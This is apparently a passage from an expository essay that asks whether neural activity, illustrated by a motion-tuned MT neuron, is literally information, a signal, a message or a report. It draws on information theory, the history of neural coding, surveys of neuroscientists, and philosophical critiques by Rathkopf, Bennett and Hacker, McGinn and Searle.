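# Whether Neural Activity Is Literally a Signal, a Message or a Report

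## How neuroscientists speak of neural activity

Neuroscientists describe nerve cells in words borrowed from human communication. They write that neurons encode and signal things, send messages, and tell or report to other parts of the brain what is happening. Only a few of these words have technical definitions. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether the words describe what nerve cells literally do or are just a convenient way to talk about cells that affect other cells. The disagreement affects how people interpret experiments. Showing that a cell's activity varies with what an animal sees does not show that any other cell uses the variation, let alone that the activity could be true or false.

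### A neuron that prefers rightward motion

A neuron is a cell specialised for affecting other cells quickly. Most neurons do this using spikes, or action potentials, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. A spike travels along the neuron's fibre to its junctions with other cells, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire a spike. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size but vary in timing and number. The simplest measure of this variation is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

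The middle temporal area, or MT, is a patch of visual cortex in primates. *Pattern Motion Processing by MT Neurons* describes it as the first area on the visual pathway largely dedicated to motion. Most of its cells fire at different rates for different directions of movement. *Neural Selectivity for Visual Motion in Macaque Area V3A* reports that 181 of 221 MT neurons (82%) were highly direction-selective when macaques viewed moving dots. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives typical rates of about 8 spikes a second in darkness and 20 when the dots move at random. A cell's rate rises as more dots drift together in its preferred direction and falls as more drift the opposite way.

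Suppose that one such cell, which we'll call the rightward cell, fires 40 spikes a second when the dots drift right and 10 when they drift left.

Neuroscientists would say that the cell is tuned to rightward motion. Tuning is the way a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the stimulus or the behaviour, and a graph of it for an MT cell usually has a single hump. A computer model of the area, *Joint contribution of adaptation and neuronal population recruitment to response level*, gives each of its 32 units a response of the form

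S = c · exp[k(cos(θ − θₚ) − 1)]

where θ is the direction of the motion, θₚ the unit's preferred direction, c the strength of the motion, and k a number that makes the hump narrower as it grows. For motion in the preferred direction the cosine is 1, the exponent is zero and the response is simply c. For motion the opposite way the cosine is −1 and the response drops to its minimum, c · exp(−2k). Real humps are fairly broad. In marmosets, according to *A simpler primate brain*, the response to a drifting striped pattern falls to half its peak height when the direction is about 33 degrees off. So the rightward cell also responds to motion that slants somewhat up or down from the right.

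A decoder is a procedure, usually a researcher's statistical model, that estimates the stimulus or the behaviour from neural activity. A crude decoder for the rightward cell would count its spikes for a second and choose "right" if there were more than 25 and "left" otherwise. It would sometimes be wrong, because the same stimulus does not produce the same count every time, so researchers pool many cells. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* uses recordings from 17 groups of 4 to 27 units (a unit is one neuron, or a few whose spikes the electrode could not separate) and reports that correlations among the cells made opposite directions harder to tell apart. Whoever builds a decoder can set the threshold using a record of which way the dots moved on each trial, which is not available to any cell in the monkey's brain.

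### The words in print

The literature on MT mixes the vocabulary of measurement with the vocabulary of communication, often within a sentence. In an abstract for *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision*, Zavitz, Hagan and colleagues (2017) wrote that neurons at an earlier stage, the primary visual cortex, "signal the direction" of local moving edges, while MT neurons "compute" a global one. *A simpler primate brain* describes MT neurons as having a "capacity to signal motion direction" regardless of the orientation of the moving lines, and adds that some cells respond as if they "see" the parts of a pattern. The paper itself puts quotation marks around "see" but not "signal", so the writers evidently thought "signal" needed no qualification. *The Complex Structure of Receptive Fields in the Middle Temporal Area* goes further. It says that an ordinary MT cell "represents the evidence"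 for one direction at one place, and that in certain unusual cells a change in overall rate could "qualitatively change the meaning of the MT spikes" for a downstream neuron.

Stronger verbs are common outside MT research. A classic 1959 paper is titled *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, and in a 1998 title dopamine neurons "report an error" in the prediction of reward. Researchers also use "read out" in two ways that are easy to confuse. They read out a direction of motion from their recordings with a decoder, and they write that later brain areas read out the activity of earlier ones. The second use suggests, without evidence, that the later areas do something similar to what the decoder does.

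"Signal" needs the most care, because it is also a laboratory word for whatever an instrument measures, such as the voltage an electrode picks up. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method of scanning the human brain at work, measures the BOLD signal, which tracks the oxygen in the blood. Vilarroya (2017) points out in *Neural Representation* that many processes besides spikes contribute to this signal, including activity at the junctions between cells and the metabolism of supporting cells. The computer model of MT mentioned above first calculates the firing rates of its units and then, with a separate set of equations, the BOLD signal that a scanner would register. No neuron responds to the BOLD signal in the scanner's data. When Zavitz and colleagues write that moving patterns "evoke strong motion signals in MT", they could mean that the electrodes registered a large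 response, or that the cells sent something on to other cells. Only the second is a claim about communication inside the brain. From here on, this report uses "signal" in that second sense, for a state that one system produces and another responds to, where the two are adapted or trained to work together.

### From telegraph wires to neural codes

Physiologists compared nerves with telegraph wires long before anyone could record from a single cell. In an 1851 speech, Emil du Bois-Reymond described the soul in its office, the brain, receiving dispatches through the nerves and sending commands to the muscles. His friend Hermann von Helmholtz used the same image. The philosopher Justin Garson cautions against making too much of the comparison. According to his *The Birth of Information in the Brain* (2015), Helmholtz used it partly to explain how a single kind of electrical event could have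 many effects. The same current can ring a bell or set off a mine, depending on the apparatus at the end of the wire, and one kind of nerve impulse can likewise produce a movement, a secretion or a sensation of light. Neither man asked how the pattern of impulses in a nerve corresponded to the stimulus that caused it.

Radio technology gave Edgar Adrian, a physiologist at Cambridge, a better instrument for studying nerves. Armies and navies had used vacuum tubes in the First World War to amplify and intercept coded messages. Alexander Forbes, a Harvard physiologist who had spent the war installing radio equipment in American ships, persuaded Adrian to try the tubes on nerves, and in January 1925 Adrian had a three-stage amplifier built on a design that multiplied weak currents some 7,000 times. On 3 November he and Yngve Zotterman attached it to the nerve of a frog's muscle. The nerve held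 fifteen to twenty-five fibres, as Garson (2003) recounts in *The Introduction of Information into Neurobiology*. They stretched the muscle and cut away strips of it, leaving fewer fibres active, until the ragged trace on their photographic plate became a regular series of equal waves. Several fibres were unlikely to produce such a regular pattern together, so Adrian concluded that the trace showed the impulses of a single fibre.

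Over the next few years Adrian and his collaborators established three regularities in many kinds of nerve. Impulses are all-or-none, meaning that their size does not depend on the strength of the stimulus. A stronger stimulus produces more frequent impulses, a relation that neuroscientists now call rate coding. If the stimulus stays constant, the impulses become less frequent and may stop, a decline known as adaptation.

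Adrian's language changed at about the same time. Garson reports that "information", "message" and "signal" hardly occur in his work before 1926, and they do not occur at all in Charles Sherrington's *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). Physiologists wrote about impulses, disturbances and reactions instead. In *The Basis of Sensation* (1928) Adrian wrote of the information that a sense organ can transmit to the brain, and in 1932 he called sensory messages "scarcely more complex than a succession of dots in the Morse Code". Garson held in his first paper that Adrian used "information" for general audiences but not in his specialist writing, but in the second he quotes a 1929 physiology journal article in which pressure receptors "convey information".

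Garson argues that the new words let Adrian ask new questions. Once a physiologist thinks of the impulses as a message, he can ask how the message conveys the strength of the stimulus, by frequency alone or in some other way. He can also see a purpose in adaptation, since a nerve that falls silent under constant pressure avoids repeating the same message. The argument is persuasive about adaptation but weaker about rate coding. Garson calls the rate principle "almost impossible to even formulate without using the language of information", yet he himself formulates it without that language, as a mathematical function from stimulus intensity to impulse frequency. With the amplifier, Adrian could have plotted that function whatever he called the impulses. More plausibly, the metaphor gave him a reason to think the plot important.

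Adrian never defined "information", so Garson reconstructs the concept from his usage. On Garson's reading, a train of impulses carries information if it consists of discrete units with gaps between them, if differences in the train correspond to differences in the stimulus, and if the same temporal pattern could occur in quite different physical mechanisms. The rightward cell meets all three conditions. None of them requires a cell that receives the impulses and uses them, and Garson notes that Adrian posited no interpreter in the brain. The neuroscientist Romain Brette has since based a critique of the coding metaphor on this omission.

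"Information" acquired a second meaning in 1948, when Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published his theory of communication. Shannon wanted to know how much an engineer could send through a noisy channel, and he considered the meaning of the messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In 1952 Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch applied his measure to a connection between neurons and calculated the maximum rate at which it could transmit information, whatever the spikes conveyed. Neuroscientists today mostly measure information in Shannon's way, often as mutual information between a stimulus and a response, but they often still use the word in Adrian's sense, to mean what a sensory nerve conveys to the brain.

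The two strands met in *Neural Coding*, a 1968 report that Donald Perkel and Theodore Bullock wrote after a work session of the Neurosciences Research Program, an interdisciplinary group in the United States. They used the term "neural coding" to cover the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system, and they listed many candidate codes, including average rate, the precise timing of spikes, the intervals between them, and patterns across many cells. "Candidate" is the right word because a feature of firing may vary with the stimulus even if no other part of the nervous system is sensitive to it.

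### What researchers mean when they say "represent"

Nobody seems to have surveyed neuroscientists about the words "message" or "report". Two surveys cover "represent", which raises much the same difficulty, since a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses in that role.

In the spring of 2016, Oscar Vilarroya of the Autonomous University of Barcelona wrote to 266 researchers who had recently published papers. Half studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The other half trained statistical classifiers on patterns of fMRI activity to infer what people were seeing or doing. He asked each researcher to give an intuitive definition of representation and to say whether it could be measured, with what measure, and in what unit (a cell, a local population, a network). He received 102 sets of answers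 (38%).

The replies gave about as many definitions as there were respondents, but all but one included both a neural component and something in the environment. Vilarroya sorted the verbs linking the two into four families. Some respondents used neutral verbs such as "point" or "designate", some wrote of carrying information, some of encoding, and some of mapping, modelling or mirroring. He warns against treating the choice of a verb as proof of a theory, and he does not say how many respondents fell into each family. He drew from the replies a definition that he thought most respondents could accept, in which a neural representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for some environmental feature in the internal workings of the brain".

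The replies about measurement do not match that definition. Respondents accepted almost any statistical association, whether linear correlation or mutual information, provided it was reliable. But an experimenter can find a correlation between firing and a stimulus without learning whether the activity stands for anything in the brain's own workings. At least one respondent saw this problem and wrote that some "representations" will be informative to the experimenter but have no direct relation to how the brain operates.

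Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described fictional experiments and asked participants which words fitted the results, rather than asking for definitions. Their team sent 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. 736 people finished the survey, and after exclusions the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read about brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures, mostly of faces and houses, and then rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the activity responds to the stimulus, processes it, carries information about it, represents it, is about it, and identifies it. The first three of the four studies gave two groups of participants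 different evidence, and the fourth gave everyone the same case.

| Evidence described | Answers |
|---|---|
| The activity came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was too small to count (p = 0.059, against a preregistered threshold of 0.005) |
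| The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or the area also had a place in a larger network for recognising them | No detectable effect on "represents" |
| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the description that it misrepresented the house |

In the first three studies, the neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around that average rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet when asked directly in the survey whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in all three disciplines said yes.

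Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused. In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Machery explained that a word is unclear when its users have few commitments about what follows from applying it, and confused when it covers two different things, in this case representations and natural signs. A representation can be wrong, as when a map misrepresents a city, but a natural sign such as smoke cannot misrepresent the fire it indicates. If neuroscientists will not say that a face area misrepresents a house, perhaps they mean only a sign by "representation".

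The fourth study is the weakest support for this. A reader commented on Favela and Machery's *Precis* of the paper (2024) that scientists may want to know more about an area before they attribute a mistake to it, and the reply conceded that the data could not rule this out. The studies of evidence have a similar limitation. Their fictional experimenters reported what the activity was correlated with and, in one condition, where the area sat in a network, but they did not alter the activity to see whether recognition suffered. A careful participant might choose the middle of the scale because the evidence was thin, while having a clear idea of what better evidence would look like. The results do show that specialists are undecided when given the kind of finding on which many published claims of representation rest.

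Others dispute what the survey implies. Richmond (2023) objects that it tests only whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Engineers model traffic with the equations of fluids without believing that traffic is a fluid, and "representation" may be useful to neuroscience in a similar way. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think the word's vagueness is unavoidable for now because nobody yet knows what form a good explanation of perception or memory will take. Both replies defend using the word, but neither shows that scientists who use it are saying something literally true of the cells.

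### Four claims about one cell

The respondents accepted that neural activity carries information but hesitated to say that it is about something. Words like "signal", "message" and "report" require finer distinctions than this one. A scientist who watches the rightward cell fire 40 spikes a second might make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The firing carries information about the direction of motion. Anyone who knew the cell's rate would be less uncertain whether the dots were moving right or left, and this can hold even if no other cell is affected.

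2. The firing is a signal. This adds a receiver: other cells respond to the spikes, and evolution, development or learning has fitted the two sides to work together.

3. The firing is a message. This adds a content, something like "rightward motion here", which the sender puts into the signal and the receiver recovers from it.

4. The firing is a report. This adds that the content concerns how things are, so that if the cell fires at 40 spikes a second while the dots drift left, the firing is false, and not just unusual.

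## What it means for a neuron to carry information

Of the four claims, only the first, that the rightward cell carries information about direction, has a unit of measurement. Scientists can calculate how much information the cell carries, in bits, using entropy and mutual information, which Shannon defined for communication lines.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. Reinagel, in *Information theory in the brain*, explains it with coins. One toss of a fair coin answers one yes-or-no question, so its result is worth 1 bit. Two fair tosses have four equally likely results, worth 2 bits. If each coin lands heads 95% of the time, two heads surprise nobody, and the entropy of the pair falls to about 0.6 bits. In general, an outcome x with probability p(x) has a surprise of log₂(1/p(x)), and entropy is the average surprise,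 weighted by how often each outcome happens:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Suppose an experimenter shows the monkey rightward and leftward motion equally often. Count the rightward cell's response as "high" if it passes the crude decoder's threshold of 25 spikes in a second, and suppose it is high on 90% of rightward trials and 10% of leftward ones. Before the response, the uncertainty about direction is 1 bit. After a high response the chance of rightward motion is 90%, and after a low response it is 10%. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The response therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about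 direction.

Now the experimenter changes the schedule so that 90% of the trials show rightward motion. The cell responds to each direction exactly as before.

| | Rightward on 50% of trials | Rightward on 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the response | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Chance of a high response | 50% | 82% |
| Chance of rightward motion after a high response | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of rightward motion after a low response | 10% | 50% |
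| Average uncertainty after the response | 0.47 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |

The figure drops to 0.21 bits mainly because there is less uncertainty to remove. Someone who ignored the cell and always guessed "right" would be correct nine times in ten. A low response leaves an observer less certain of the direction than before seeing it, since half of the low responses now come from rightward trials. Mutual information is still positive because it is an average, and the more common high responses outweigh the low ones.

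The figure depends on the schedule of stimuli. If the dots always drift right, the cell carries no information about direction, however briskly it fires. The same is true if they drift only up or down, provided that the cell follows the tuning formula given earlier and its responses to both are equally variable. Up and down are both 90 degrees from its preferred direction, so the formula gives them the same response. The statement "This neuron carries 0.53 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stimuli and their probabilities. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2011), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, warn that neuroscientists who apply the formulas without understanding the assumptions behind them can reach wrong conclusions. Treating the figure as a property of the cell alone would be one such mistake.

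### Bits per second

Most stimuli outside the laboratory change all the time, so physiologists usually want an information rate. They often reverse the subtraction, to I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which gives the same answer. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf describes how they measure the two terms in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*. They present a wide variety of random stimuli to bring out the cell's full range of responses, which gives H(Y). They repeat one stimulus many times to see how much the response varies when nothing outside the animal changes, which gives H(Y|X). The difference is the part of the cell's variability that depends on the stimulus. For H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion across the eye, one such estimate is 81 bits a second.

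Another method uses a decoder, a procedure for reconstructing the stimulus from the spikes. Reinagel describes an experiment in which researchers showed a retina a randomly flickering light, recorded the spikes of several cells, and looked for the decoder that best reconstructed the flicker. Any information about the light in the reconstruction must have been in the spikes, because a decoder can lose information about the stimulus but cannot add any. The result is a minimum estimate of the information in the spikes, and a better decoder might raise it.

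Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, lists three standard estimates for sensory neurons, published together in 1999:

| Neuron | Bits per second | Coding efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Frog, hearing | 133 | 90% |
| Cricket, sensing movement of the air | 294 | 50% |
| Electric fish, sensing electric fields | up to 200 | 50% |

Coding efficiency is a neuron's measured information rate divided by the maximum possible if all the variation in its spikes followed the stimulus. *Coding efficiency and information rates in sensory neurons* calculates this limit from the entropy of the spike trains and reports high rates, within a factor of two of it. At 50% efficiency, half of the entropy in a cell's firing is related to the stimulus. Estimated rates for MT cells in monkeys are much lower in absolute terms, from 5.5 to 12 bits a second.

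The frog figure also depends on what the frog heard. *Naturalistic stimuli increase the rate and efficiency of information transmission* (1995) compared broadband noise with sounds that had the frequency content of natural calls, and the rate was two to six times higher for the naturalistic sounds. The summary that gives 133 bits a second for calls gives 46 for noise, at an efficiency of about 20%.

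### If every correlation is information

The formulas also apply outside the brain. Some philosophers conclude that information is present wherever two variables are statistically related. Rathkopf quotes an encyclopedia entry by Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny, according to which a variable carries information about a source "if its state is correlated with the state of the source". Rathkopf traces the appeal of this permissive view to Fred Dretske, who in 1981 tried to explain knowledge and meaning in terms of something that did not already involve them. Correlation suited his purpose because hardly anyone doubts that it exists.

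On the permissive view, information is present in places where nobody would look for a neural code. The heart beats faster when a person runs, so the firing of cells in the heart varies with running speed. If encoding is only a relation of this kind, heart cells encode running speed. Schultz and Gava (2019), in *Neural codes*, hold that nobody can understand the brain without information theory, but they reject this example on the ground that a reasonable analysis would pick out the appropriate coding variables. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replies that the dispute is about what makes an analysis reasonable, and that their definition of a code, as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity, does not settle it. He adds that scientists study how rain depends on air pressure without calling the relation a code. Rain does carry information about air pressure on the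 permissive view, so anyone who uses "encodes" to mean "carries information about" must also say that rain encodes air pressure.

This is a serious objection to the word "encodes" but a mild one to "carries information". A zoologist with a heart monitor could estimate how fast an antelope was running. The sentence about heart cells is true, and it sounds odd only because listeners expect it to explain something about the antelope. Rathkopf gives two cases that show the difference between carrying information and using it. The hair on a person's head moves with the wind, but no mechanism in the body uses it to find the wind's direction. Crickets have fine hairs on their legs that also move with the air, and their nervous systems use the movement to detect predators. The hair could carry as many bits about the wind in one case as in the other, so to find out which animal uses the information,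 one would have to look at what happens after the hair moves.

### Rates as a measure of performance

Rathkopf thinks that the permissive view cannot be what physiologists have in mind when they publish a rate. Almost everything in a brain correlates with something else, so if information were only correlation, having a lot of it would be unremarkable. Yet physiologists treat 294 bits a second as a measure of how well a cell performs, and they design experiments to bring out its best performance. To do that, they have to choose the right stimuli, which depend on what the cell is for. Rathkopf defines a cell's function in evolutionary terms, as whatever cells of that kind did in the animal's ancestors that helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. He concludes that a measured rate presupposes a function.

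He anticipates the objection that nobody knows a neuron's evolutionary history in such detail. He answers that physiologists need only assume that the stimulus best suited to a cell's function is the one that maximises the mutual information, and then search for that stimulus. He concedes that other assumptions are possible, such as that evolution favoured the most information for the least energy.

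This answer weakens the argument it is meant to protect. A physiologist can find the best stimulus by searching for the highest rate, without knowing the neuron's function beforehand. The search yields many rates, each correct for its own stimuli, and the physiologist infers the function from the highest. The frog's auditory neurons carried 46 bits a second about noise whether or not frogs have any use for noise. Rathkopf is right about the phrase "the information rate of this neuron", since only a function could single out one of the many rates as the neuron's own, but the rate for a particular set of sounds can be specified without reference to a function.

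Rathkopf also argues from what the next cell can use. Suppose a nocturnal animal encounters bright light half the time, dusk a quarter of the time and darkness a quarter of the time. A sensory neuron has a different state for each light level and responds without error, so it carries 1.5 bits about the light. A motor neuron responds to the sensory neuron, but it responds in the same way to the "dusk" and "dark" states. We could say that the sensory neuron carries 1.5 bits, some of which go unused, or we could merge those two states and say that it carries 1 bit. Rathkopf prefers 1 bit, because he takes claims about neural information to be claims about usable bits. He calls the unused part of the relation an idle correlation.

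He concedes that 1.5 bits follows from the probabilities, but denies that biologists can learn anything they want to know from the figure. That concession is enough for the weakest of the four claims. A scientist who has recorded only from the sensory neuron and reports 1.5 bits has made no mistake. Discovering that the animal can use only 1 bit takes a separate experiment on the motor neuron.

Rathkopf also argues that the term H(Y|X), which physiologists call neural noise, presupposes a function. To regard this variation as useless, he says, is to assume that the cell's job is to inform other cells about the stimulus. Calling the variation "noise" does assume this, but subtracting the term does not. Suppose that the rightward cell also fires faster when the monkey pays attention. An experimenter studying direction would count the extra variation as noise, while one studying attention would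 count it as information, and neither would have to decide what the cell is for.

### Whether meaning comes back in

If rates did presuppose functions, they might presuppose meaning too, and Rathkopf argues in *What kind of information is brain information?* that they do. On his analysis, saying that a neuron transmits Shannon information means that it is part of a system that handles meaning, that the system works better the more it can exploit differences in the states of its parts, and that someone could in principle measure how efficiently it exploits them. He argues on evolutionary grounds that neurons are unlikely to have become so efficient unless the differences in their firing bore on something in the world and helped guide the animal's behavior.

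He brings meaning back at the level of the larger system. He denies that a single spike train has any particular content, partly because one neuron contributes so little to what the whole animal does. He also insists that bits do not measure meaning. Two strings of ones and zeros can have the same number of bits and mean different things. The sentence "it is currently raining" has one meaning, but it carries more information for someone in a windowless room than for someone outside.

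Even this limited return of meaning is doubtful, because a performance can have a function without having a meaning. The amount of blood a patient's kidneys filter per minute is a measure of how well they perform their function, but nobody thinks that filtering is about anything. Rathkopf would reply that neurons, unlike kidneys, guide actions through their correlations with the world. But then the meaning comes from guiding actions, not from the number of bits, and he needs separate evidence for that guidance. In a later commentary, *Modest and immodest neural codes*, Cao and Rathkopf (2019) distinguish the codes that scientists attribute to neurons from "modest" codes that neurons might learn for themselves. They defend only the modest codes against Brette's criticisms, and expect these codes to explain only a limited amount.

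### Whether the figures are objective

Some physiologists have written about information as if it were a fluid. Rathkopf quotes the retina researchers Markus Meister and Michael Berry, who compare tracking its flow through a neural system to measuring blood flow in the vessels. He objects that blood in a blood bank is still blood, and its volume does not depend on who receives it, whereas the number of bits does. In his example, a photograph of a puppy has a coded order hidden in the file. The modem that downloads the file may handle two million bits, while the recipient, who is waiting to learn whether to attack or hold back, gets one bit.

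This dependence on a receiver can make information look subjective. In another of Rathkopf's examples, a politician picks one of four prepared speeches at random. The audience learns a great deal from the speech, but the speechwriter, who already knows all four, gets exactly 2 bits, all from the opening words. Rathkopf quotes Randy Gallistel and Adam King, who found it "deeply unsettling" that the amount of information depends on what the receiver already knows.

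Rathkopf replaces the knowing subject with a mechanism. On his definition, something conveys information if it correlates with a variable that matters to the organism and a receiver mechanism has the function of exploiting that correlation. There is a fact about what such a mechanism can distinguish, and biologists can investigate it. His best example is the fly's H1 neuron. Each side of the brain has one, and it connects to cells that control horizontal turns, so an observer can tell from the fly's flight whether the neuron's spikes had their effect. When a neuron's role is obscure, or when it has several roles that no experiment can separate, he expects no single estimate to be final. The rightward cell is much more like these neurons than like H1, because many other MT cells respond to the same motion and a monkey uses motion for many purposes.

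The definition does not clearly exclude the heart, though. Heart muscle responds to the cells that set its rhythm, and this response sends more blood to a running animal's legs. It is hard to say whether the muscle therefore has the function of exploiting a correlation with running speed, or only of contracting when stimulated. Rathkopf calls the definition loose and says he did not intend it for sorting cases.

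His defence also confuses being relative with being subjective. The figures of 0.53 and 0.21 bits are relative to the experimenter's schedule, but everyone who has the schedule and the responses will calculate the same numbers. The figures are therefore objective, just as a train's speed is objective although it is relative to the ground. A receiver mechanism is needed only for the stronger claim that the bits are usable.

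### Why information needs no sender, receiver or truth

So a scientist who says that the rightward cell carries information about direction has to show fairly little. They must be able to say which directions the monkey saw and how often, and which feature of the response they used in the calculation, such as the number of spikes in one second or the timing of each spike. They must also show that the relation is not due to chance, because random scatter in a small set of trials usually looks like a little information. They don't have to show anything about other cells.

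The claim also doesn't require a sender. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the cell's firing and the direction of the dots each carry 0.53 bits about the other, even though the cell sends nothing to the screen. Reinagel notes that the word "information" suggests that a sender intends something or that a receiver values it, but the theory implies neither. A randomly flickering display has more entropy than a view of a real scene, even though the flicker is meaningless.

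The claim can be true without a receiver. If a surgeon cut the fibre connecting the rightward cell to the rest of the brain and the cell went on firing as before, no other cell could respond to its spikes, but an experimenter who recorded them would still calculate 0.53 bits. Brette makes a similar point in *On the notion of information in neuroscience* with an unmarked thermometer. The height of the liquid carries as much Shannon information about temperature as a reading in degrees would, but it is useless to someone who does not know how height and temperature are related.

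Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether a response is true or false. The cell gives a high response on 10% of leftward trials, and in the formula these trials weaken the relation between firing and motion but don't count as falsehoods. Suppose the cell instead gave the high response on 90% of leftward trials and 10% of rightward ones. If a high response were a report of rightward motion, nine out of ten such reports would now be false, but the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits.

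## Whether only persons can send messages or make reports

A message, unlike mutual information, needs a sender, and some philosophers hold that only a person, or at least a whole animal, can send one. If they are right, no experiment could show that the rightward cell's spikes are a message or a report, because the claim would make no sense.

### The mereological fallacy

The best-known version of this objection comes from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which is ascribing to a part of an animal something that makes sense only of the whole animal. (Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes.) On their view, a person's brain does not think, just as an aeroplane's engines do not fly. They admit that this is not strictly a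 fallacy, since calling a brain thoughtful is not an argument, but they believe it leads people into bad arguments.

Rathkopf sums up how the charge applies to information:

1. Words for what agents do apply only to persons.
2. To say that a thing processes information is to use such a word.
3. Neurons are not persons.
4. Therefore, neurons do not process information.

The argument looks stronger with "sends messages" or "makes reports" in place of "processes information", because these are things that people ordinarily do.

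Neurons are not persons, but the restriction to persons is too narrow even for the two critics. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) define a person as a moral agent with language, rights and duties. A dog is not a person by this definition, but they have no objection to saying that it sees or wants something. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, is deaf or is conscious. On their view, the thing need not be a person, but it must be able to behave in ways that would show that it sees, wants or thinks something. A toddler who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can walk to the sofa or look puzzled when the cat has gone. Likewise, the rightward cell cannot point at the screen, answer a question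 or correct itself.

A fairer version of the premise would therefore restrict such words to whole animals. But many words apply to both wholes and parts, and Bennett and Hacker accept some of them. A leg can hurt, and a stomach digests food, as does the animal. The philosopher Carrie Figdor adds that a planet rotates and so do the nuclei of its atoms. So no general rule about parts and wholes settles whether a part of an animal can send a message. The critics have to show that sending a message is like thinking and unlike digesting. The behavioural test establishes this only if messages, by their nature, must show in an animal's behaviour.

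The premise about information depends on what "information" means. Bennett and Hacker say that a brain does not contain information as a book does, or possess it as a person does. They say there could be no neural code, because a code requires encoders and decoders who agree on conventions. But they allow that someone can derive information from a brain, as a scientist can from tree rings. The rightward cell's 0.53 bits are information of this kind, so the argument counts only against claims that use stronger words, not against the claim that the cell carries information about direction.

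Even there, scientists can avoid the charge. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) lists four ways that Bennett and Hacker accept: using a word in a derivative sense, extending it by analogy, giving it a second and unrelated meaning, and using it as a metaphor. A neuroscientist could declare "message" a technical term, but would then have to avoid conclusions that follow only from its everyday meaning.

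Patients whose surgeons have cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain behave oddly when experimenters show them pictures. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one hemisphere is ignorant of what the other sees. They said the right hemisphere cannot communicate what it sees to the left, so the left makes up its own interpretation of what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker object that the cut, together with the different functions of the two halves, explains part of the behaviour, and that ascribing knowledge to hemispheres explains nothing more. They have a good case against "ignorant" and "interpretation", but "communicate" is easier to defend. Saying that one half cannot communicate with the other can mean that activity which depends on the picture no longer reaches the other half. This describes what the surgeon interrupted without supposing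 that either half knows anything.

### McGinn's telephone wires

In *Information and the Brain*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that neurons can't send messages because they know nothing. People send messages on purpose, to pass on something they know, but a neuron "doesn't have any information to send". People can use neurons to send messages, as they use telephones, but the neurons don't send the messages any more than telephone wires do. When a woman decides to raise her arm, for example, she sends a message to her muscles through her neurons, perhaps without being aware of it.

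McGinn concedes in a footnote that cognitive science "can survive expunging the error", but he still recommends writing out "Neurons don't transmit information" a hundred times. He thinks a theory cannot explain how minds come to have information by starting with neurons that already have it. For most of neuroscience, though, his correction would change only the wording of the results.

McGinn bases his correction on the principle that information must come from conscious beings and be received by them. But his own examples include people sending messages to their muscles, which are not conscious. If the receiver does not have to be conscious, he needs some further reason why the sender does.

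Vision is an even harder case for McGinn's account. The monkey does not know that the dots are drifting right until its visual system has responded to them. It therefore cannot be the knower who uses the rightward cell to send the message "rightward motion here", because it would already have to know what the message is supposed to convey. McGinn could consistently answer that nobody sends a message in this case and that one event merely causes another. But then his telephone analogy would justify saying that the brain sends messages to the muscles, but not that the eye sends messages to the brain.

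### Searle on what depends on an observer

John Searle's objection starts with computers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he describes how a person encodes information as voltages, the circuits pass through a series of electrical states, and someone interprets the result. The voltages count as zeros and ones only because people treat them that way. Searle calls such properties observer-relative. A physicist who knew everything about the circuits, but nothing about how people use them, would find no symbols in them.

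Searle argues that if any assignment of symbols were enough for computation, the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but would not remove the deeper problem that somebody outside the system has to do the interpreting.

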